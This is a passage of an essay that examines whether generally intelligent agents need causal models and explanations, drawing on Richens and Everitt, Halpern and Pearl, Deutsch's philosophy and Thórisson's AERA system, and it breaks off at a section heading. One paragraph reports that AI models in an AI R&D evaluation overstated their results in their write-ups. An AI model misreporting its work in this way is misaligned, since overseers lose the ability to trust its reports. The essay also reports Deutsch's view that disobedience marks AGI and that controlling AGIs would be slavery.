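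The agent also learns immediately what has changed. According to *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, this is unnatural because real agents have to discover changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt anticipated this objection, arguing that knowing about the change can only make the task easier, so an agent that has to discover the change needs at least the same knowledge. This is a good answer for an agent that performs well straight away, but not for one that needs a week to find out what has changed and performs badly in the meantime.

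In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that have to work out from experience which environment they are in. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, and any nearly optimal agent is likely to reach that state, then the agent's memory must differ between the two. For example, if a robot could be in either of two kitchens, and the same wet floor requires a different action in each, it must remember something that tells the kitchens apart. But the memory could be as simple as a label for each kitchen. To recover how each environment responds to actions, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory is good enough to predict how well each action would serve a range of test goals.

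*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the 2024 theorem, like the 2025 theorem, implies nothing about how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. To recover the model, an observer also needs unlimited and exact answers from the agent. *Math for AI safety* sets mathematicians the problem of finding how many experiments would be enough if each one revealed only a single action, chosen partly at random.

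Experiments on changed conditions give mixed results. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) discusses evidence that ordinary training can match or beat methods designed for such conditions, and that it does better with all the available inputs than with only the causal ones. The paper attributes this to hidden common causes, like the cooking in the second kitchen. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), a model given the correct causal graph did no better on unfamiliar data than a model without it when both could observe everything. The graph helped when observations were incomplete or the layout changed.

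These findings do not contradict the theorem. An agent that is robust to all the shifts must have causal knowledge, but adding causal structure to a model may not improve it on the few shifts in a particular test. The findings do show that a system can become more robust without learning the full causal network.

### New goals and new surroundings

The 2025 theorem concerns an agent that pursues many goals in one environment, while the 2024 theorem concerns one that pursues a single goal as its environment changes. From the two results together, Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new environments than with new goals.

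To see why, suppose that the kitchen has a moisture sensor with a warning light. At each moment the robot observes both the floor and the light. It knows that running the dishwasher tends to be followed by a wet floor and a lit light, and that mopping is followed by a dry floor and an unlit light. This is enough to plan for any goal involving the floor and the light. The robot does not need to know whether the water turns on the light or the light somehow produces the water, because both possibilities fit the same transition probabilities. The difference starts to matter when the owner disconnects the light. (If disconnecting the light were one of the robot's own actions, it would already have to know the result.)

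Transition probabilities do contain some causal information. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that they can be used to answer questions at Pearl's second level about the effects of the agent's own actions, as long as choosing an action amounts to an outside intervention. The result holds even for agents that act partly at random and do well only on average.

Whether generality requires knowledge of causes therefore depends on what generality includes. An agent that only has to pursue many goals in one unchanging environment needs to know what its own actions do, but it needs to know more if it must also perform well as soon as other people or events change its surroundings. Most people would expect a generally intelligent robot to handle at least some of these changes. This makes the causal half of thesis 2 plausible, but the 2024 theorem proves it in full only for agents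 that can handle a far wider range of changes than any household is likely to produce.

### What an explanation adds

None of this yet shows that the agent must have explanations. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, use causal models to define explanation, but they make it relative to what a particular hearer already knows. A proposed explanation must meet four conditions:

1. The hearer already accepts the fact that needs explaining.
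2. In every situation that the hearer considers possible and in which the explanation is true, it would be enough to cause the fact.
3. The explanation includes nothing unnecessary.
4. The hearer considers it possible that the explanation is true and possible that it is false.

Suppose the puddle comes from a worn seal. An owner who knows that worn seals leak but hasn't looked at this one needs to be told that it is worn. An owner who has seen that the seal is worn but doesn't know what it does needs a piece of the causal model instead, namely that worn seals let water out. A plumber who knows both facts needs no explanation. The robot's causal model of the dishwasher could be the same in all three cases, so the robot also needs to know something about the hearer to choose the right explanation.

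A cause is not always an explanation. In one of Halpern and Pearl's examples, two arsonists drop matches in a forest that one match alone would not have burned down. Each match is a cause of the fire. But naming one arsonist does not explain the fire to someone who thinks that this arsonist might have acted alone while lightning burned down the forest. For that person, the explanation has to include both arsonists.

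Explaining a particular event also involves Pearl's third level, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. In the leaking kitchen, the floor would be wet on 80 evenings out of 100 with the dishwasher kept on, and on 20 with it kept off. The dog might knock over its water bowl on those 20 evenings whether the dishwasher is on or off. They would then be among the 80, and keeping the machine off would have prevented 60 of the 80 wet floors, or 75%. Or perhaps somebody washes up by hand when the machine is off, and splashes the floor on exactly the 20 evenings when the machine would not have leaked. Keeping it off would then have prevented all 80.

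No experiment that only switches the machine on or off can distinguish these cases, because the family can't live through the same evening both ways. Nayebi proves that, in general, even knowing the exact effects of every action isn't enough to answer such questions. Answering them requires further assumptions or a more detailed model, such as one that includes the dog. Nayebi places Richens and Everitt's result at the second level as well.

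Richens and Everitt write that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", but by understanding they mean having learned a causal model. They suggest that people could extract such a model from a capable system and use it to understand what the system controls. Those people would then have an explanation, but the system might still have no account made of parts it could inspect, criticise and reuse. The theorems therefore do not establish the explanatory form of thesis 2. They also do not address how an agent learns about causes, a process for which Thórisson thinks explanations are indispensable.

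Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation is also quite permissive. They describe a television that sometimes loses its picture for unknown reasons. In their first model, the failure may have no explanation, but adding a variable that merely names the unknown cause creates one. They remark that people have introduced gods in this way, and that doctors name clusters of symptoms so that the names can serve as explanations. A robot could likewise attribute the puddle to a "wetness factor" in the kitchen and meet all four conditions without helping the owner work out what to repair.

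## Deutsch's argument that intelligence is the creation of good explanations

The "wetness factor" would fail David Deutsch's test for a good explanation, which is that it must be hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. A robot could blame a wetness factor for a puddle anywhere, and if the floor were dry, it could say the factor was absent. A worn door seal accounts only for puddles that start under the dishwasher door after the machine has run, and most changes to this explanation would stop it from accounting for the facts. Deutsch believes that general intelligence is the ability to create explanations like this one.

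He presented the argument in the book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in "Creative blocks" (2012), an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries in a shortened version. It has four main premises:

1. Knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticise their guesses.
2. Good explanations are hard to vary, which is why some of them hold far beyond the cases that prompted them.
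3. People are universal explainers, able in principle to explain anything that has an explanation.
4. Predicting the future from past data is a different ability, and improving it does not lead to the ability to create explanations.

Deutsch concludes that an AGI must be able to create new explanations, which is the strongest form of the explanatory half of thesis 2. His conclusion follows partly from his definition of "AGI" as a program with every cognitive ability characteristic of people. But it also depends on premises about how learning works, and those could be wrong.

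### Conjecture and criticism

Deutsch takes his account of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper. Every theory begins as a conjecture, and experiments and arguments eliminate the ones that fail. A theory that survives is still a guess, but it is rational to act on it while its rivals look false. Popper rejected the view that people learn general truths by induction, or inferring them from repeated observations. The fact that the sun has risen every day so far does not logically imply that it will rise tomorrow, and Deutsch thinks every attempt to repair this inference has failed. In Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, he explains that Popper solved the problem by denying that knowledge needs such support.

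Deutsch uses the calendar as an example in a passage from "Creative blocks", quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. He had seen years beginning with "19" on thousands of consecutive occasions, but he was not surprised when they one day began with "20". He knew how people number years, so he knew when the pattern would end.

He also admires an argument in Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. Icebergs come from glaciers, which form on land. A character reasons that since there are more icebergs in the far south than in the far north, there must be a southern continent. The argument does not rely on anyone having found continents in similar places before.

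### The seasons

Deutsch's best-known illustration compares two explanations of the seasons. In the Greek myth, Hades carries Persephone off to the underworld, and she must return there for part of every year. While she is away, her mother Demeter grieves and the earth turns cold.

Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, points out that one can vary this story in two ways. Another god could replace Demeter without changing any prediction. And if the Greeks had learned that Australia is warm while Greece is cold, they could have revised the story to say that Demeter sends the warmth south.

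The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted about 23.4° from the perpendicular to its orbit and points in the same direction all year. In June the northern hemisphere leans towards the sun. At a latitude of 50° north, the noon sun then stands about 63° above the horizon (90 − 50 + 23.4). In December it stands at about 17° (90 − 50 − 23.4). The sunlight falling on level ground is proportional to the sine of this angle, so at noon it is about three times as strong in June as in December. June days are also longer.

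Changing the assumed tilt to account for milder winters would also change the predicted height of the noon sun, the length of every day and the latitude beyond which the sun does not rise in midwinter, all of which anyone can check. The explanation also has what Deutsch calls *reach*, because the same geometry implies that the southern hemisphere has the opposite seasons and that Mars, whose axis is also tilted, has seasons too.

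But a good explanation need not have much reach. In Naval's interview *David Deutsch* (2023), Deutsch imagines someone working out how to get a delivery person to bring parcels to the right door. The solution might be impossible to vary but useless to the neighbour. He thinks most good explanations are like this. A robot could therefore produce many good explanations, none of which help it in the next house.

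### Universal explainers

Deutsch is certain that AGI is possible. According to a principle called the universality of computation, a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object in as much detail as one likes, and a brain is a physical object. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) adds that human brains could think anything an AGI could, limited only by speed and memory.

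The claim that people are universal explainers is a conjecture about minds, and it does not follow from the universality of computation. A laptop is a universal computer, but it does not explain anything until someone writes a program that can. Deutsch thinks the ability to explain comes all at once, so that a program with the basic capacity for new ideas could have any idea.

Deutsch argues that prediction is a different ability from creating explanations because of what programmers can specify in advance. They can list the correct outputs of a program that converts temperatures, but they cannot list acceptable new explanations of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity, unless they have already thought of them. He similarly argues that nobody in 1900 could have predicted the role of nuclear power, since predicting the discovery would have meant already making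 it.

People can often recognise a solution that they could not produce, though. A commenter in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* suggests that a program could generate hypotheses about dark matter and check them against existing data. Another replies that testing every possible hypothesis would take far too long, just as a Go program could not consider every sequence of moves. This is a good objection to blind search, but it does not rule out a machine that learns to guess well.

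### Measuring how hard an explanation is to vary

People often complain that "hard to vary" is vague. When Walker asked Deutsch what standard he had in mind, Deutsch answered that people must have refuted the rival explanations and the assumptions behind them. Someone could defend a flat Earth by saying that light bends in a way that makes the Earth look round, but this would spoil many other explanations without replacing them. By this standard, whether an explanation is hard to vary depends on everything else people know. The standard is sensible for scientists, but an engineer could not apply it by examining a single model inside a robot.

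Elton tries to find something an engineer could measure. He treats both explanations and predictive models as functions that turn observations into predictions, and he distinguishes two quantities.

*Internal variability* is how much a model can be changed without changing its predictions. Elton proposes to measure it by the size of the *Rashomon set*, the set of models that fit the data equally well. A smaller set is better. The set is named after a Japanese film in which witnesses give very different accounts of the same death. The leak and mopping models belong to the same Rashomon set because they fit the same 100 evenings of records equally well.

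*External variability* is how much a model must change to fit new data from outside the range it learned from. Let s be the trained model, written as a program, and let t be the shortest program that reproduces the new data. The external variability is H(t | s), the length of the shortest program that produces t when given s. Again, lower is better. The tilt explanation needs no change to fit reports from Australia, so its external variability is close to zero.

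Elton acknowledges practical problems with both measures. He knows of no easy way to find the size of the Rashomon set for a neural network. No algorithm can compute H exactly, so he suggests approximating it by searching for the smallest change that reproduces the new data within some margin of error. Someone must also decide which variations and which new data count, because without restrictions one can turn any explanation into any other.

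The measures also miss part of what Deutsch means. An engineer can reorder ten units in a network layer, along with their connections, in more than three million ways without changing any predictions, but these orderings are not rival accounts of anything. Elton's second measure, external variability, has a worse problem. The myth scores well because adding "and the other way round in Australia" takes only a few words, yet Deutsch objects to the myth because it is so easy to repair. A false theory with a rigid structure might need a complete rewrite and would score badly. External variability is therefore closer to a measure of reach.

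*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which concerns explanations of what happens inside neural networks, offers a different formula. It gives an explanation E the score

hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E),

where Acc is accuracy and k is complexity. E is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum, so that small modifications do not raise the score. If they must lower it, the myth fails as it should, since replacing Demeter with another god changes neither accuracy nor complexity. The result still depends on how one measures complexity and which modifications count as small. Deutsch would also distrust the preference for simplicity, having remarked that "Demeter did it" is very simple and very easy to vary.

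### Whether experience could be enough

Many researchers think some form of induction works. Their usual model is Bayesian learning, in which a learner gives each hypothesis a probability and raises or lowers it as evidence arrives. Deutsch accepts the mathematics but denies that knowledge grows this way. One of his reasons is a theorem that Popper and David Miller published in the 1980s.

Suppose a robot thinks the dishwasher's seal is equally likely to be worn or sound. The floor will be wet on 80% of evenings if the seal is worn and on 20% if it is sound. The theory that the floor will be wet both tonight and tomorrow starts with a probability of 34%, which rises to 68% if the floor is wet tonight. Popper and Miller split this theory into the part that the evidence implies, "wet tonight", and a remainder, "if it is wet tonight, it will be wet tomorrow". The remainder starts at 84%, because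 it counts as true whenever tonight is dry, and falls to 68% once the floor is wet. By their theorem, evidence can never raise the probability of this remainder. Deutsch concludes that evidence does not support the part of a theory that goes beyond the evidence.

The calculation is right, but the conclusion is doubtful. Experience has raised the robot's probability for a wet floor tomorrow from 50% to 68%. The robot has learned something useful, because it needs to know about tomorrow's floor.

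Deutsch's better objection is that the robot could learn this only because "worn" and "sound" were already on its list. In his 2019 essay he writes that Bayesian updating can choose among existing guesses or fine-tune them, but cannot produce a new one. Defenders of induction answer with Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme whose list includes every hypothesis a computer could express, with more weight given to the simpler ones. But no computer can carry out the scheme in full, and practical versions still have to find good hypotheses among an enormous number of bad ones. One commenter in the same online discussion compares calling creativity "just search" to calling dark matter "just physics", which would not explain what dark matter is.

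The calendar example is less convincing. Several commenters point out that people do not learn about dates from a list of years alone. They have experience of counting, schools and other people, and a learner with all of that could predict the change to "20" with ordinary statistics. Deutsch's criticism works against simple extrapolation, but not clearly against a system that has learned from much of what people have written.

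### Everyday competence

The most important objection for household robots is that people rarely need new explanations. Naval reports that researchers in Silicon Valley say good explanations are for physicists, and that a machine could handle ordinary life by recognising patterns.

Deutsch argues that ordinary competence already depends on creating explanations. In his 2019 essay, he describes early humans learning to make fire by watching their elders. A learner who sees someone cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what each action is for, or their own attempt will fail as soon as the materials differ. Deutsch thinks children learn language the same way, by guessing at meanings and correcting their guesses. Apes can copy useful behaviour without understanding its purpose, but he says this limits how complex the behaviour can be.

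Suppose a robot watches its owner wipe the kitchen floor with a cloth. If it copies only the movements, it will not know what to do when the cloth is missing. If it understands that the aim is a dry floor, it can use a towel. This supports the claim that imitation needs some model of purposes, but it does not show that the robot has to invent one, because it could use Bayesian updating to choose "drying" from a short list of familiar aims. Household tasks with a new purpose are probably uncommon.

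Language models become fluent by another route, learning mostly by predicting text, but they need far more language than children do. Elton estimates that a child has heard about 100 million words by the age of ten, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on roughly 3,000 times as many. Children may therefore learn differently, as Deutsch believes, although their genes and other senses could also compensate for hearing fewer words. Elton thinks the brain learns most of perception and movement by fitting large amounts of data, and that only a further, creative system produces good explanations. He considers this system necessary for human-like AI, but allows that a superintelligent machine might work in some other way, as aeroplanes fly differently from birds. If so, thesis 2 would be false even if Deutsch were right about people.

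### What AI has discovered

Deutsch said in 2023 that talking to an AI program for a while shows that it only repeats what people have told it. This is no longer true of the best systems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from the estimate given by a known formula. The problem had been open since 1859, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

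The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. People could specify in Lean what would count as a proof without knowing the proof, which answers part of Deutsch's argument about specifications.

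In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede list several earlier results from the same year. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem, like the Riemann hypothesis, was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The proof set off a dispute about how much of the work was done by the AI and how much by human mathematicians. In October, OpenAI published hundreds more solutions to old problems.

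These results are awkward for Deutsch whether or not the ideas that AI contributed to the proofs are explanations. If they are, then machines have created explanations, and current methods do lead towards what he calls intelligence. If they aren't, then a machine can make major discoveries without explanations. He could compare such a machine to biological evolution, which in his view creates knowledge but not explanations. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* gives this comparison some support. Mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof, and Zador likens Claude's approach to the brute-force search that the chess computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov.

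AI does worse where it has no proof-checker like Lean to test its ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) reported on two models that tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. On Popper's account, one reason may be that the models had to criticise their own conjectures, whereas in mathematics they can leave the criticism to a proof-checker. Still, this was a single task, and many human researchers would also fail to match a method that another team had just discovered.

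### Whether a proof is an explanation

A proof can establish that something is true without explaining why. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes that each cover two adjacent squares cannot cover the remaining 62. A computer could prove this by trying every arrangement. A shorter argument is that every domino covers one black square and one white square, but the two missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and only 30 of the other. This argument has what Deutsch calls reach, because it also applies when any other two squares of the same colour are missing, whereas the computer would have to start its search again.

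The proof of the Riemann hypothesis currently looks more like the computer search. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge released the code without an ordinary paper. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he said a written version would run to 60,000 pages and guessed that most of the material was unnecessary. Deutsch replaces testing with other forms of criticism in mathematics, so a proof can be a good explanation in his sense. But a proof is easy to vary if one can delete most of it without harming its conclusion.

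De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof must give people insight to count as a proof. This is too strict, since the computer checks leave no serious doubt that the theorem is true. Their standard also depends on what human readers understand, and mathematicians may yet find a short, reusable idea in the 17 million lines. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, describes this kind of work as giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

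### Deutsch on language models

Deutsch admires current AI but does not think it is turning into AGI. He told The Spectator Australia that researchers are nowhere near AGI and that current large language models are not the way to get there. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he responds to a test that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed for a future model. Deutsch says that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, not turning prompts into output.

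By this standard, the Riemann proof would not show general intelligence, however illuminating it was, because a person chose the problem. An earlier result on the same subject is slightly harder to judge, because Anthropic describes it as the unintended by-product of a request to Claude, which then offered to write it up as a paper. But choosing motivations and creating explanations are separate requirements, and a system could meet either without the other.

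Deutsch also says that we should reject any theory that is shielded from criticism, and he has described what might change his own mind about AI. He told Naval that he would begin to take a chess program seriously if it said, without anyone having planned it, that it preferred draughts or tennis. He regards disobedience as a mark of AGI, and thinks that AGIs would be people, so controlling them would be slavery. Few owners want a household robot that would rather do something other than its chores. If Deutsch is right about general intelligence, a household robot should not have it, and the case for giving the robot explanatory models has to rest on how well they help it do its work.

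## Thórisson's argument that general learning requires explanation

Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, has a more practical reason than Deutsch for thinking that machines need explanations. His *explanation hypothesis* is that a machine learning about unfamiliar things without a teacher has to generate explanations to correct its own mistakes. If it is true, a robot that can learn its way around any home needs explanations even if it never makes a scientific discovery.

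These explanations are for the learner's own use, not for other people. Thórisson uses "self-supervised learning" to mean learning without a teacher, where a teacher is any outside help designed to improve a particular learner's progress. In machine learning, the term normally describes training in which the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a language model predicts the next word of a text.

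### From novelty to explanation

Thórisson imagines a learner in a world with far more possible arrangements than anyone could list. (Twenty yes-or-no facts about a kitchen already allow more than a million combinations.) The learner can observe only a small part of this world, can remember only a fraction of it, and cannot stop the clock while it thinks. The argument then has eight steps:

1. A general learner knows almost nothing about some of the things it meets, and has to build up knowledge of them by interacting with its surroundings.
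2. It can learn more than its designers foresaw, so it must sometimes invent new kinds of element and relationship.
3. Much of what it first comes to believe will be wrong or useless, so it has to treat its beliefs as hypotheses that it can revise.
4. To form sensible hypotheses, it must pick out the relevant part of what it already knows. Nobody can do this in advance, because relevance depends on the new thing and on the learner's current goals. The learner must work it out on demand from evidence, which involves *abduction*, or reasoning from something observed to a hypothesis that would explain it.
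5. Some of its hypotheses will conflict, and it learns successfully only if it reduces these conflicts over time.
6. To reduce them, it must judge how useful each hypothesis is for its goals, using arguments for and against. A coherent set of such arguments is an explanation.
7. The learner can produce such an argument for any set of rival hypotheses about the same thing, and this also takes abduction.
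8. General learning without a teacher therefore depends on explanation.

Suppose a robot finds a puddle in front of the fridge for the first time. Most of what it knows, such as how to fold towels, is irrelevant. It has to pick out what it knows about worn seals, melting ice and the dog's water bowl. It might then have two hypotheses, that the fridge is leaking and that the dog spilled water. If the puddle comes back while the dog is away for the weekend, the robot has an argument against the second hypothesis and should look at the fridge.

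The robot uses abduction twice, first to come up with the two hypotheses and then to choose between them. Thórisson suggests that a learner with several methods of producing explanations could also use abduction to work out which methods are more reliable.

Thórisson's idea of a valid explanation is close to Halpern and Pearl's. It compares competing models to identify a sequence of events without which the outcome would have been different. But Halpern and Pearl start from a causal model that somebody has already written down, while Thórisson wants to know how a learner could create one for itself.

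### What would follow

Thórisson draws four conclusions about how a general learner must work.

Thórisson argues that a learner must be able to reason, though not necessarily consciously or deliberately. His example is a person about to drink from a cup, who does not run a laboratory test to check that it still contains coffee. The cup was full, it doesn't leak, and the person has taken only one sip, so there must be some left. A learner never has time to check everything, so it has to draw conclusions like this by combining facts from other occasions. Thórisson does not think people work through these steps every time they pick up a cup. With practice the knowledge becomes very fast to use, but people can still take it apart and examine it when they need to.

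Thórisson argues that a general learner must also know about cause and effect, because statistics alone leave out the direction of a causal relationship, which an agent needs to know to get anything done. However, his eight steps do not mention causes. They are part of the argument because most theories of explanation involve them, so this conclusion is only as strong as the claim that the learner's arguments are explanations in the usual sense. A learner that weighed rival hypotheses about mere correlations would also fit the eight steps. Richens and Everitt's theorem better supports the need for causal knowledge, although it requires a very demanding kind of robustness.

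The third conclusion is that the learner needs some capacity for reflection, the ability to inspect its own knowledge. It must be able to pick out a pattern in its experience and treat it as a distinct thing. For example, when someone turns a cup, the curve of its handle appears to change. A learner that groups these changing curves as a "handle" can work out that turning the cup back will restore the earlier view.

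Lastly, its models must be made of smaller models that it can recombine. A robot with one small model of seals and another of melting ice can combine them when it first sees a leaking fridge, whereas with separate if-then rules it would need a new rule for every new situation.

### Four tests of understanding

Thórisson and several colleagues had earlier proposed that learners understand a phenomenon to the extent that they can predict it, achieve goals with respect to it, explain it and recreate it. A robot that understood the leaking dishwasher could predict the puddle, keep the floor dry, give the reason for the leak and recreate the leak, perhaps in a simulation.

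A machine might pass some of these tests and fail others. Prediction belongs to thesis 1, and achieving goals may require only knowing what one's own actions do. The explanation hypothesis adds that a machine must generate explanations to learn the other abilities across many domains without a teacher.

Thórisson has proposed a similar test for AGI. He is quoted on *All posts by Kristinn Thorisson*, a page of the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, as requiring a machine to learn autonomously, innovate and pursue new objectives, and also to explain, predict, create and simulate things. This test makes explanation part of the definition of AGI, so it cannot be evidence that general learning needs explanation. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) defines general intelligence as "work on command", which leaves open whether general learning needs explanation. Two of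 these three researchers had worked with Thórisson on AERA, the system he helped to design.

### Objections and replies

Some of the objections Thórisson considers concern his definitions. For instance, a critic might say that an argument has to establish the truth, which a learner in a complicated world can rarely do. Thórisson replies that an argument only needs to be useful. If flamingos are pink because of what they eat, then changing their diet should change their colour. A learner can test such statements and prefer those that more often turn out right.

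A more basic objection is that a machine might learn without reasoning. Thórisson replies that experience arrives piece by piece, so the learner has to revise some of its beliefs without starting over. Its knowledge must therefore have parts that it can find and assess separately. Whatever process assesses them must rank the options, which he considers functionally equivalent to reasoning.

Another objection is that the hypothesis seems to require a *language of thought*, an inner system of symbols with something like a grammar. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended this idea, but the evidence for it is limited. Thórisson replies that his hypothesis requires a language of thought only in the loosest sense, a mind that manipulates information by some rules. This answers the objection, but almost any computer program has a language of thought in that sense.

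Thórisson tries to strengthen this reply with Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, which he says gives mathematical support to the view that a learner who builds up models over time will end up with knowledge made of parts. The theorem does not show this, because what it calls a model is only a rule for responding, which need not have parts. He also calls the theorem one of the most widely accepted foundations his view could have, which is hard to reconcile with the disputes about what it proves.

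Losing Conant and Ashby's theorem weakens Thórisson's argument less than it seems, because none of the eight steps uses it. The case for models with parts has to rest on his other argument, that a learner with limited memory can cope with an enormous variety of situations only by reusing pieces. This argument about efficiency is plausible, but it is not a proof. Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem could not replace Conant and Ashby's, because an observer can extract a predictive model from an agent whose knowledge has no separate parts.

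### The rabbit

The last objection is that animals and neural networks learn without anything that looks like argument. A rabbit finds its way through a forest and avoids danger, but it does not appear to weigh hypotheses.

Thórisson replies that the rabbit does rely on explanations, to the extent that its learning is general. The rabbit doesn't need to be aware of these explanations, be able to inspect the process that produces them, or be able to use them for anything else. Thórisson thinks animals combine small amounts of deduction, induction, abduction and analogy without the explicit symbols people use when they think aloud, though the rabbit's brain still has to work with separate pieces of information.

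The reply makes the hypothesis consistent with rabbits but very hard to test. If someone found a general learner that did not seem to explain anything, Thórisson could say that its explanations were hidden. To find evidence against him, a critic would need to know what a learner without hidden explanations would be like.

### What counts as an explanation

Thórisson comes closest to answering this when he describes the minimum needed to judge between hypotheses. This requires at least two hypotheses, each relating two or more things, with one thing in common, and a piece of evidence that favours one of the hypotheses. He regards this judgement as essentially a form of abduction.

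A very simple program meets this standard. The robot from the discussion of Popper and Miller starts by treating the dishwasher's seal as equally likely to be worn or sound. After one wet evening, it multiplies and divides a few numbers and concludes that the seal is 80% likely to be worn. It has two hypotheses, one piece of evidence and a judgement, so it has performed abduction. Deutsch would say that it has not explained anything, because somebody else supplied both hypotheses.

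If calculations like this count as explanations, the hypothesis is probably true, because it is hard to see how anything could learn about unfamiliar things without some way of favouring the beliefs that work better. But then the hypothesis amounts to little more than that, and many people who reject thesis 2 could accept it. A neural network that adjusts its internal numbers after each mistake also comes to favour what works, although Thórisson would object that it has no separate hypotheses to compare.

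If an explanation has to be an explicit argument about causes, made of parts that the learner can inspect, the hypothesis is a much stronger claim and would support the explanatory half of thesis 2. But the eight steps do not establish this stronger claim. Step 4 requires only that the learner find relevant knowledge using evidence, and Thórisson adds in a note that both the evidence and the argument may be implicit. A learner could find relevant memories by similarity, much as a search engine finds pages that share words with a query.

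A more interesting claim between these two readings is that a general learner's knowledge must have parts it can revise separately. This follows fairly naturally from the reply about learning piece by piece. It can also be tested by checking whether systems without such parts can keep learning.

### AERA

Thórisson and Eric Nivel, with colleagues in several countries, designed AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture), a system intended to learn in the way the hypothesis describes. According to OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA*, the European Union funded AERA's early development from 2009 to 2012, and Cisco Systems has supported it since 2019.

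An AERA system begins with a *seed*, a small amount of code containing its first goals and some initial knowledge. It then builds a large number of small causal models. One might be that if the robot's hand and a cube are in the same place, and the robot issues the command "grab", the hand will then hold the cube. The system uses such a model to predict the result when the conditions hold and the robot issues the command. It also works backwards from a result that is one of its goals to the conditions it must bring about, which its designers call abduction.

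A model's confidence is the number of times it has worked divided by the number of times the system has had evidence about it. The system learns when a prediction fails or when it unexpectedly achieves a goal. It can discard a bad model without affecting the others. According to OpenAERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system also treats its own operations as knowledge that it can reason about.

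### The television interview

AERA's best-known demonstration is a mock television interview, which Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues describe in *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language* (2014). Two people talked to each other through animated figures on a screen, with a table of virtual objects between them. A system called S1 received their speech and movements and had to learn to play either part.

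In the first experiment, the interviewer told the other person to pick up coloured cubes and spheres and put them somewhere else. After watching for about two and a half minutes, S1 could give or follow such instructions. It made no mistakes in ten minutes of interaction with a person. It had learned that "there" goes with a pointing gesture, and that "it" refers to the object people are attending to.

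The second experiment used 100 words and much longer sentences. The interviewer asked about recycling, for example whether making a glass bottle or an aluminium can releases more greenhouse gases. After about 20 hours of observation, S1 could ask and answer questions without errors, though nobody had given it a grammar.

S1 learned a lot about conversation from very little data, but its seed already contained basic commands, the categories of its sensory data, and goals such as pleasing the interviewer, which meant getting a "thank you" or a new question. For the first experiment, the seed also contained models of what happens when the hand moves or grabs. The speech recogniser let only the 100 words through, and the people's answers were always correct.

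Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that S1 has difficulty with hidden causes, which explanations of unfamiliar things often have to include. S1 learns only when it observes something it did not predict, so it is poorly equipped to discover that a worn seal inside a door is causing a puddle.

### Learning to grasp a sphere

In *Causal Generalization via Goal-Driven Analogy*, Sheikhlar and Thórisson (2024) later tested whether AERA could apply what it had learned to new objects. They guided a simulated robot arm through grasping two cubes. The arm used one command to open its fingers slightly for the small cube and another to open them wider for the large one. It then had to pick up three objects that were familiar in size but new in shape.

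The standard version of AERA could not have done this, because its model for the wide grasp required a large cube and so did not apply to a large sphere. The extended version searched for a known model that would achieve its goal and compared that model's conditions with the new situation. Three of the four conditions matched, so it made a new model that did not require the object to be a cube.

The new model's starting confidence was 0.75 times the old model's. If the old model had worked nine times out of ten, for example, the new one would start at about 0.68. The arm then tried the grasp, and the new model's confidence rose when the grasp succeeded.

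This clearly illustrates step 4, because the system picked out knowledge relevant to a goal. It did so by counting matching facts, which is an argument only in the loose sense. The arm also received each object's shape and size as facts, whereas step 2 would require it to work out for itself that size was worth noticing.

Sheikhlar and Thórisson leave larger problems and real-world use to future work. Sheikhlar's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Causal Generalization* (2024), includes this experiment. The examiners called the thesis's results a substantial step towards autonomous systems but would have liked somewhat more complex and diverse examples.

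### Whether AERA uses explanations

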